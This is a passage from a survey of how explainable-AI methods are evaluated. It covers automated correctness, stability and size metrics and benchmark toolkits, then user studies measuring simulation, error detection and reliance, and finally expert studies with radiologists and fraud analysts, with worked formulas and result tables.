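### Planted answers and randomised models

As an example of a test on synthetic data, Nauta and colleagues describe artificial pictures of flowers in which only the colour of one part separates the classes, so a correct explanation should highlight that part. If G is the set of planted features, one simple score is the share of the attribution that falls on them:

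share = (sum of |aᵢ| over features in G) / (sum of |aᵢ| over all features).

A score of 1 is perfect. Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting nearly perfect task accuracy as evidence that the model learned the intended rule, although Baer and colleagues' warning about accurate models still applies.

The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues needs no planted answer. Researchers often score it with a rank correlation ρ(a, a′) between the attributions before and after randomisation, and a value near 1 means the explanation method fails. Nauta and colleagues suggest randomising several times, in case two explanations are similar by chance.

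Even this simple test is open to dispute. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that Integrated Gradients seemed insensitive to the weights because of how they computed the correlation and compared the maps by eye. It does not claim that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy.

### Stability and size

Some metrics do not measure correctness at all. Max-sensitivity, also by Yeh and colleagues, measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations. With a(x) as the explanation of input x, it takes the largest change in the explanation within a small distance r:

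max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ over all x′ within r of x.

Researchers measure how much an explanation changes across a limited number of nearby inputs, and a lower score is better. A method that returned the same map for every image would therefore get the best possible score, zero. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning that the model's output must also stay the same for these inputs, because if the output changes, the explanation should change too.

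The size of an explanation is easier to measure. For rules or highlighted words, researchers can count the parts. For attributions they often use entropy, which is low when a few features hold most of the total. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

Scores of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 1.07, and four equal scores give 1.39. An explanation that put all the weight on feature 4, the least influential in the example, would have an entropy of 0, the best possible result. Size and stability therefore mean little unless the explanation has passed a correctness test.

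### What toolkits and benchmarks hold fixed

Two laboratories that both report a deletion score may have used different replacement colours, models or images. Shared software removes some of these differences.

Quantus, a Python library, provides common code for the metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues list 27 of them, covering correctness, stability, size, randomisation and other properties. Users supply a model, some inputs and their explanations, and can run every metric on the same material. Users also choose the settings, so two published scores are comparable only if the model, data and settings match.

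OpenXAI supplies datasets, including synthetic ones, along with trained models, explanation methods, metrics and public leaderboards, so new methods can be tested on the same models and data as earlier ones. M4 focuses on correctness and applies the same metrics to image and text models. Both benchmarks evaluate only feature attributions, so neither can rank a heatmap against a counterfactual or a written explanation.

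*DocXEval* shows how many choices remain in a harder case, where models read documents using their words, page layout and image together. Some explanation methods score whole words or image patches, while others score hundreds of thousands of separate numbers, so coarser explanations automatically look simpler. Saifullah and colleagues therefore added up the scores within each word or patch before comparing methods. They also scaled down the totals for larger groups of scores, so that a long word would not seem important just because the model splits it into several pieces.

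They also chose replacement values by experiment, looking for ones that remove information without also disrupting the model with unfamiliar inputs. For each candidate, they replaced 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the words and patches at random and measured how well the model still performed. With all of this held fixed, Occlusion performed best overall.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

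In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose scoring explanations without removing features from individual inputs. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They regard this as an automated counterpart of forward simulation.

The idea is easiest to see with partial dependence plots, which show one curve per feature. To draw the curve for age, a researcher sets everyone's age to 20, averages the model's predictions, then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. Selbæk and Hammer centre each curve around zero, read off its value for a new person, and add the readings to a constant:

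g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₙ(xₙ).

They then compare g with the model f on data that played no part in making the explanation:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between f and g) / (sum of squared differences between f and its average).

A score of 1 means the explanation reproduces the model perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the model's average output. Only the constant in g is fitted to the model, because a flexible learner could raise the score by finding patterns in the data that the explanation doesn't contain.

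SHAP and LIME give scores for individual cases instead of curves, so Selbæk and Hammer convert the scores into curves. For each feature, they sort the training cases into 20 groups by the feature's value, average its scores within each group and join the averages. For LIME, whose coefficients are slopes, they first multiply each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

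Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798 on average, accumulated local effects (a method similar to partial dependence but designed for correlated features) 0.713, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. Shuffling the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values, lowered the score to −0.654 for partial dependence and −0.416 for SHAP, so the score does depend on what the explanation contains.

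Selbæk and Hammer also applied the same grouping and averaging to the model's own predictions, without using any explanation, and refitted the weights of the curves. This scored 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP and 0.805 for partial dependence under the same conditions. The explanations scored higher, but a simple average of the model's predictions achieved most of their score.

The ranking also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary. Partial dependence beat SHAP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. SHAP did better on the real datasets, where features are related.

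A sum of separate curves cannot describe features that act only in combination. If a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero, both partial dependence curves are flat and the score is 0, even though the curves are correct. Selbæk and Hammer therefore report how much of the model the best possible additive summary could capture. When features are independent, readers can use this figure to tell whether a low score is due to a poor explanation or to a model that is unsuited to this kind of explanation.

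An explanation whose outputs match a model's isn't necessarily correct, since the two may agree for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues raise this objection to all metrics that compare only outputs. If age and year of birth always change together, an explanation that attributes the predictions to the wrong one will reproduce them just as well.

### Correct but useless explanations

Even a perfect test of correctness would not show that an explanation helps anyone. A complete printout of a network's weights describes the network accurately, but almost nobody could use it to challenge a loan decision. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their own metric has the same limit, since a method that spread its information over forty features would score well and be "useless to a practitioner".

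Other supporters of measurement also value studies with people. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed only automated metrics but still call human evaluation the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people. Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments in which saliency maps improved people's predictions of a model only slightly or not at all. Metrics that measure an explanation's size address part of the problem, since short explanations are usually easier to read, but counting features does not show whether the reader knows what those features mean.

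## The case for user studies, and how they yield numbers

Supporters of user studies argue that whether an explanation is understandable depends on who receives it. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". A chart of SHAP scores may be clear to a statistician and meaningless to a loan applicant, but its deletion score is the same for both because the formula uses only the model, the input and the ranking of features. Such a metric can test whether an explanation accurately describes the model, but not whether anyone learns something from it.

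In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) argue that user studies are key to finding out what a method is worth, because explainable AI exists to meet the needs of society. But after analysing 607 papers with user studies, they conclude that most lack basics such as a baseline or placebo explanations, and that the participants and tasks bear little resemblance to real ones.

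User studies can also compare different kinds of explanations. A deletion score needs a ranking of pixels, so it can't compare a heatmap with a set of example pictures, but people can attempt the same task with either. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) presents an evaluation framework built around this idea.

Explanations can also mislead people. A test of correctness might expose a false explanation, but only a study of people can measure how much it influences them. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with a model that made bail decisions using race and gender. Some of the 41 participants saw a false explanation that cited acceptable features, such as earlier time in jail. They were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as people who saw no explanation,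 although its decisions were the same.

Cost is less of an obstacle than critics suggest. Kim and colleagues paid $70 to study one method with 50 people, who each worked for about seven minutes at $12 an hour. At that rate, testing all 416 combinations of method, dataset and model in Saifullah and colleagues' benchmark would cost about $29,000, although documents would probably take longer to judge than pictures. Kim and colleagues think the time and expertise needed to design a study are a greater burden than the cost.

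*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts 97 papers with user studies into four groups by what the studies measured: understanding, trust, usability, and the performance of people working with an AI. Each group contains several measures, and researchers calculate them in different ways.

### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation is the most direct test of understanding. If an explanation has taught someone how a model works, that person should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. The simplest score is

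simulation gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

Suppose participants predict a model's output correctly 60% of the time without explanations, 72% of the time with method A and 66% of the time with method B. The gains are then 12 percentage points for A and 6 for B. Researchers can also divide each gain by the largest possible gain, here 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, which gives 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B.

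| Condition | Accuracy | Simulation gain | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.60 | | |
| Method A | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.40 = 30% |
| Method B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.40 = 15% |

The gain and the share of the possible improvement rank methods the same way within one experiment, but may rank them differently across experiments. If a third method raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86 on an easier task, its gain of 0.06 equals B's, but its 30% share of the possible improvement equals A's. A paper that reports the gain but not the share should therefore include the starting accuracy.

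In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed input. Every prediction is right or wrong, so this is easier to score than Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, in which people name the change themselves. The same approach works for models that write text. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which examines the use of language models in place of participants, cites a finding that explanations help more with tasks that require skill than with those that require knowledge.

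A badly designed simulation test can produce high scores with useless explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early experiment that combined four safeguards:

- In the forward test, participants saw explanations for one set of inputs and made predictions for another. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who saw it for a test input could simply read off the answer.

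- Participants made predictions before and after they saw explanations, which gave each person a baseline.

- The model was right on half of the forward test inputs and wrong on the other half. One of the networks was about 83% accurate on ordinary data, so a participant who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer every time could have scored 83%. On the balanced inputs, this strategy scores only 50%.

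- Participants had to answer every question. Some explanations are rules that cover few inputs, and they would look better than they are if people could skip the rest.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three for poor screening results or for answering implausibly fast, and tested ten a second time with a different method and dataset. This gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The two datasets were excerpts from film reviews, which a network classified as positive or negative, and personal records, from which a network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

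The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights to features, and Anchor gave a rule under which the prediction would probably stay the same. Prototype showed the most similar known case, and Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that reversed the prediction. Composite combined all four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while making predictions.

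The counterfactual test used edited inputs, half of which changed the model's prediction. In one example, the model rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" and replaced a few other words. LIME had listed "funny" and "moment" as the positive words, and the edit kept both, so a careful reader could infer that the prediction would stay positive. With LIME or Prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

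In another review, the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the prediction became negative. Anchor's rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" would probably be positive, which gave participants no information about a review without the word. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no method improved on the first round.

Across both kinds of test, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points. The average starting accuracy was 70.7%, so the gain was about 38% of the possible improvement. Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. The other gains, including those from Composite, which gave participants the most information, were not clearly different from zero.

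Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 gains, grouped by dataset and type of test, and about one would reach significance at the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. Prototype is also a separate neural network, so its users may have had an easier model to predict.

The design also did not control for extra study. In the forward test, participants studied the examples twice and saw explanations only the second time, so some of the improvement might have come from the repetition. A control group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown this. The problem is smaller for comparisons between methods, since all participants studied the examples twice.

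### Catching errors and hidden bias

Explanations should also help people notice when a model is wrong. Researchers can show participants a mixture of right and wrong outputs and ask which to accept. Two scores describe the answers:

sensitivity = right outputs accepted / all right outputs

specificity = wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs.

Someone who accepts every output has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. When half of the outputs are wrong, accuracy is the average of the two scores, so this person scores 0.50, the same as someone who guesses.

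Labarta and colleagues proposed an objective test of how helpful explanations are. In 2022 they recruited 139 people, mainly through the social media pages of a Berlin university. Participants saw a photograph, its true label and one explanation, but not the model's answer, and judged whether the model had classified the photograph correctly. Each person answered four questions per method, two where the model was right and two where it was wrong.

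Five of the six methods, including LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), produced heatmaps. LRP passes the output back through the network to assign scores to pixels. The sixth method, Confidence Scores, showed the model's confidence in its top three predictions. The last column of the table is calculated from the other results.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of answers that called the model wrong |
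|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence Scores | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.644 | 45% |
| GradCAM | 0.603 | 0.784 | 0.421 | 32% |
| LRP | 0.583 | 0.748 | 0.417 | 33% |
| SHAP | 0.558 | 0.335 | 0.781 | 72% |
| LIME | 0.545 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 46% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.532 | 0.561 | 0.504 | 47% |

(The formulas printed in the paper for sensitivity and specificity have the wrong denominators, but the reported values fit the standard definitions above.)

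Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP helped people question the AI the most. But participants who saw SHAP heatmaps called the model wrong 78.1% of the time when it was wrong and 66.5% of the time when it was right. Such a strong tendency to call the model wrong would raise specificity even if the heatmaps contained no information. Participants' accuracy with SHAP was 0.558, only slightly better than guessing, so SHAP seems to have made them suspicious much more than it helped them find errors.

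Participants were clearly most accurate with Confidence Scores, but these scores do not show which parts of a picture mattered. They may have worked best because a model that strongly favours one answer is more often right, which is useful to know but explains little. The study also had no group without explanations. Participants knew the true label and could have guessed that the model would get a blurry or crowded picture wrong, so some might have scored above 0.50 with no explanation.

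A test like this can also penalise a good explanation. Labarta and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised a picture of a horse from a photographer's tag in the corner. A heatmap that highlights the tag is correct and valuable, but it would lead a sensible participant to say the model was wrong, and the test would count this as a mistake.

Researchers can avoid this problem by building a bias into the model and asking participants about it directly. In one study, which Labarta and colleagues summarise, Achtibat and colleagues trained one of two image classifiers to rely on the borders of pictures. Participants then used explanations to decide whether a bias had affected a prediction. The score is again the share of correct answers, but an explanation that reveals a bad reason for a correct output counts in the method's favour.

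Kim and colleagues used two tasks to compare four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, and BagNet is itself a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of a picture. ProtoPNet compares regions of a picture with patches of training images, called prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruiting all 950 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

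In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. Kim and colleagues used pictures of bird species, which few people can name, and removed the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also tested the two heatmap methods on pictures of everyday objects. The results for birds were:

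| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: right predictions believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Agreement: wrong predictions believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Distinction: correct choice when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Distinction: correct choice when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
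| Average length of study, in minutes | 6.9 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

Participants believed most of the model's wrong predictions, whichever explanation method they saw. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already assumes. When the model was wrong, people who saw four GradCAM heatmaps were hardly better than chance at identifying the right answer.

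The methods also rank differently on the two tasks, even with the same pictures and the same kind of participants. With ProtoPNet, people believed right predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5.2 points for GradCAM, but GradCAM did much better in the distinction task when the model was right.

Kim and colleagues also had to simplify the explanations. ProtoTree can take up to ten steps to reach a decision. This overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and separated the prototypes by class, which is not how such models work. It also calls fine-grained ratings of vague ideas unreliable. The scores therefore apply to versions of the methods that lay people could manage in a few minutes, and people with more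 time and training might do better with the originals.

Researchers sometimes also measure how long people take. A shorter time is better only if accuracy does not fall, since people can finish fastest by accepting every output. In HIVE, participants took about twice as long with ProtoPNet as with GradCAM, partly because ProtoPNet also required them to rate how similar the matched regions were.

### Decisions made with the model's help

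Many explanations accompany advice that a person is free to reject. The obvious outcome to measure is then the accuracy of the final decision, compared with the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone, and the person given advice without an explanation. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone, the model is right 80% of the time, and people who see its advice are right 76% of the time. If adding an explanation raises this to 78%, the explanation adds two percentage points, but people would still do better by copying the model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the term complementary team performance for the more ambitious result in which person and model together are more accurate than either alone.

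*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) was one of the largest early studies of such decisions. The researchers recruited 3,800 people through Mechanical Turk for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

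In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight features, and either its full formula or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for the typical ones. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

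After ten practice apartments, participants in the four groups with a model went through three steps for each of twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, u is the participant's guess at that prediction, e is the participant's own estimate and a is the actual price, then

simulation error = |m − u|

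deviation = |m − e|

prediction error = |a − e|.

For example, someone might guess that the model will predict $1.0 million for an apartment. The model predicts $1.2 million, the person then estimates that the apartment sold for $1.1 million, and the actual price was $1.3 million. The person's guess was $200,000 away from the model's prediction, and their estimate was $100,000 away from the model's prediction and $200,000 away from the actual price.

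People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers expected. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, all four groups with a model estimated prices better than the group without one, but worse than the model itself.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result.

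This is strong evidence that correctness alone is not enough. The formula was the whole model, so it was a perfectly correct explanation, and a test of correctness could hardly have faulted it. Yet it helped people predict the model's output while making them worse at noticing the model's mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among these participants, those who saw the formula no longer differed clearly from those who did not. A short on-screen message removed most of the harm, so a user study measures an explanation together with the display around it.

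### Appropriate reliance

Final accuracy does not show whether people follow advice for good reasons. If a doctor's diagnosis agrees with correct advice, the advice may have changed her mind, or she may have reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants for one answer before they see the advice and another after. They count only cases in which the first answer differs from the advice, because when the two match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

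They combine the answers into two ratios, whose formulas also appear in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024):

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Suppose a group receives correct advice after 25 wrong first answers and wrong advice after 15 correct first answers. An explanation might change the results as follows.

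| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Right answers kept, out of 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correct final answers, out of 40 | 24 | 26 |

An explanation can improve people's accuracy simply by making them more willing to follow an AI whose advice is usually right. In a study that measured only accuracy, the explanation would look useful, but with a worse model it would lower accuracy.

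Real explanations can have opposite effects on the two ratios. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations led people to correct more of their wrong answers than feature-based explanations did. But people who saw examples also kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the loss could be from 1.0% to 24.6%.

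In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the increase is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

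For numerical estimates, researchers often use weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

A person who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The score is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It also doesn't depend on whether the advice was good, so a high score may mean blind trust.

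Asking participants for their own answer first can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment, with 1,000 people, those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers suggest that people who had already priced an apartment themselves were more likely to notice its odd layout.

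The order of the questions matters too. In a pilot, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment just before they saw the model's prediction for it. Those with the two-feature formula soon learned it, and their first estimates, which were meant to be independent, moved towards the model's. In the full experiment, the researchers therefore collected all twelve first estimates from participants before showing them the model.

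### Rating scales

Researchers can also ask people what they think of an explanation. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Other researchers use questionnaires with several items, such as Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale. These give a more stable score than a single item because one misread question or careless answer has less effect on the total.

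To validate a scale, its designers usually begin by asking specialists whether the items cover what the scale is meant to measure. They then give the questionnaire to many people and check whether the items belong together. A common statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score).

If a scale has four items, each with a variance of 1, and the total score has a variance of 10, Cronbach's alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. If answers to the items were unrelated, the total would have a variance of 4 and alpha would be 0. Researchers often treat values above about 0.7 as acceptable.

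A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but not what it is. Designers therefore also check whether scores agree with other measures of the same quality, differ from measures of other qualities, and stay similar when the same people answer again. A satisfaction scale that passes these tests measures satisfaction well, but satisfied people may not understand the model. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants' ratings predicted correct answers.

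Stated reliance is somewhat closer to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses, such as naming birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses, such as driving. The same participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done.

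## The case for studies with domain experts

Most participants in the bird and apartment studies knew little about the subject, and their mistakes had no real consequences. Fraud analysts and radiologists know their fields well and work under time pressure, and their mistakes can cost money or harm patients. Supporters of expert studies argue that these differences determine whether an explanation is worth using, so only studies of experts doing their own work can show whether it is.

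Domain knowledge matters in a study because experts check explanations against their own experience, which lay participants lack. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts and then interviewed them. One analyst looked closely at an explanation only if earlier ones had consistently fitted their experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and worked faster as a result.

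How much an explanation helps can also depend on the user's experience. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experienced ones no significant benefit. Testing only the less experienced clinicians would have overstated the benefit to experts.

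Simplified tasks also leave out the costs of different errors and the option to refer a case to someone else. An online retailer usually loses more by sending goods to a thief than by blocking an honest customer, who may pay with another card. An analyst who is unsure can pass the order to a senior colleague, which is slower but safer. Forward simulation, which asks participants to predict a model's output, includes neither of these, and Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that few people's jobs consist of making such predictions.

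Studies with domain experts should use a real task with a measure that reflects its goals, real data, participants who normally do the work, and a design that isolates the effect of the explanation. They can still fail on the last point. In an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery better when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. But the researchers compared this only with the anaesthetists working without the model, so the predictions might account for all of the improvement.

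### Overlap with what experts mark

Some researchers use experts only to mark the part of an input that matters, and then calculate how well a heatmap matches it. Nobody makes a decision with the explanation. The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both the expert and the heatmap mark / area that at least one of them marks.

The overlap measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose an X-ray is divided into 100 squares, and a radiologist marks 12 of them. A heatmap gives every square a score, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off above which a square counts as highlighted.

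| Cut-off | Squares highlighted | Also marked by the radiologist | Marked by at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 20 | 10 | 22 | 0.45 |
| Loose | 40 | 12 | 40 | 0.30 |

The heatmap is the same in all three rows. Another score, the hit rate, needs no cut-off. It is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the marked area, so the rest of the map doesn't affect it.

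Neither score measures correctness. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung mainly from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a correct heatmap highlights the tube, and its IoU with the radiologist's outline of the lung is close to zero. Overlap therefore measures plausibility, unless the researchers know that the model uses the marked region. They might know this, for example, because they planted a feature there and confirmed that changing it changes the output.

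*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven saliency methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. GradCAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven did worse than a radiologist who marked the same images. The gap was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes. This is good evidence that the heatmaps cannot replace a radiologist's outline, but it doesn't show whether the heatmaps misrepresented what the classifier relied on or the classifier relied on areas outside the outlines.

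Radiologists' outlines, published as CheXlocalize, have become a standard test for heatmaps. *MedicalPatchNet* introduces a chest X-ray classifier that produces its own heatmaps. The paper uses CheXlocalize to compare them with heatmaps from GradCAM and two similar methods applied to a different network. Because both the classifier and the explanation method differ, either could explain a better overlap with the radiologists' outlines.

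*Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for heatmaps, combines the two questions in its definition of the task. Methods should highlight the regions that influence the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". No heatmap for the lung classifier could both highlight the regions that influenced its prediction and match human reasoning.

Breast imaging has the same difficulty. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, cites a benchmark in which GradCAM scored 0.41 on a test much like the hit rate. None of the 14 studies measured whether explanations changed radiologists' readings or workflow.

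### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments with the same three analysts show how much the design of an expert study matters. The analysts reviewed orders for an online retailer whose model gives every order a risk score. The retailer automatically accepts low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review the orders in between, where the model is least certain.

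Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). The analysts began with only the details of each order, then also saw the model's score, and finally also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. All three methods used the same layout, so differences in appearance could not favor any of them.

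The analysts judged 200 orders in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method. They were most accurate with the order details alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this recovery as statistically significant. But Jesus and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between any explanation method and the score alone, and conclude that the methods had "a worse impact than desired".

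The sample was also unrealistic, because the researchers selected orders so that half were fraudulent. The analysts still accepted most orders, as they would at work, and caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud in every condition. With half the orders fraudulent, this brought their accuracy close to that of guessing.

For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes:

- They used the real rate of fraud among reviewed orders, 15%.

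- Analysts could pass an order to a senior colleague as well as accept or reject it.

- There were 500 orders in each condition.

- Two placebo conditions showed explanations made of random features, or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

- The main measure was money lost instead of accuracy.

The researchers call the new measure percent dollar regret:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions.

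They estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the order. An accepted honest order is worth four times its value, because the customer is likely to return. Blocking an honest order loses the sale half the time and the future purchases a tenth of the time, so it costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value.

Suppose 100 orders are worth $100 each and 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. Two analysts might compare as follows.

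| | Honest orders blocked | Frauds missed | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 10 | 5 | 85% | $800 + $1,500 = $2,300 | 6.8% |
| Analyst B | 2 | 10 | 88% | $160 + $3,000 = $3,160 | 9.3% |

Analyst B is more accurate but costs the retailer more. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because accepting every order would be right 85% of the time.

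The table below gives the results of both experiments. Their decision times are not comparable because the second experiment adds ten minutes for every order passed to a senior colleague.

| Shown to analysts | First: accuracy | First: seconds per order | Second: accuracy | Second: dollar regret | Second: seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
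| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the second experiment, the score made analysts more accurate instead of less. It also saved about 28 seconds per order, about 22 of them because analysts passed fewer orders to senior colleagues. Compared with the score alone, explanations did not significantly change accuracy or dollar regret, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest dollar regret, although these differences could be due to chance.

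The new design therefore reversed the effect of the score and removed the apparent benefit of explanations. The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can say which one was responsible. The two experiments' results on explanations also differ less than the second paper suggests, because neither experiment found that explanations reliably made analysts more accurate than the score alone.

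Explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 36% with LIME and 33% with TreeInterpreter. They were less confident with random and irrelevant features than with real explanations, so they apparently noticed the difference, but dollar regret was about the same.

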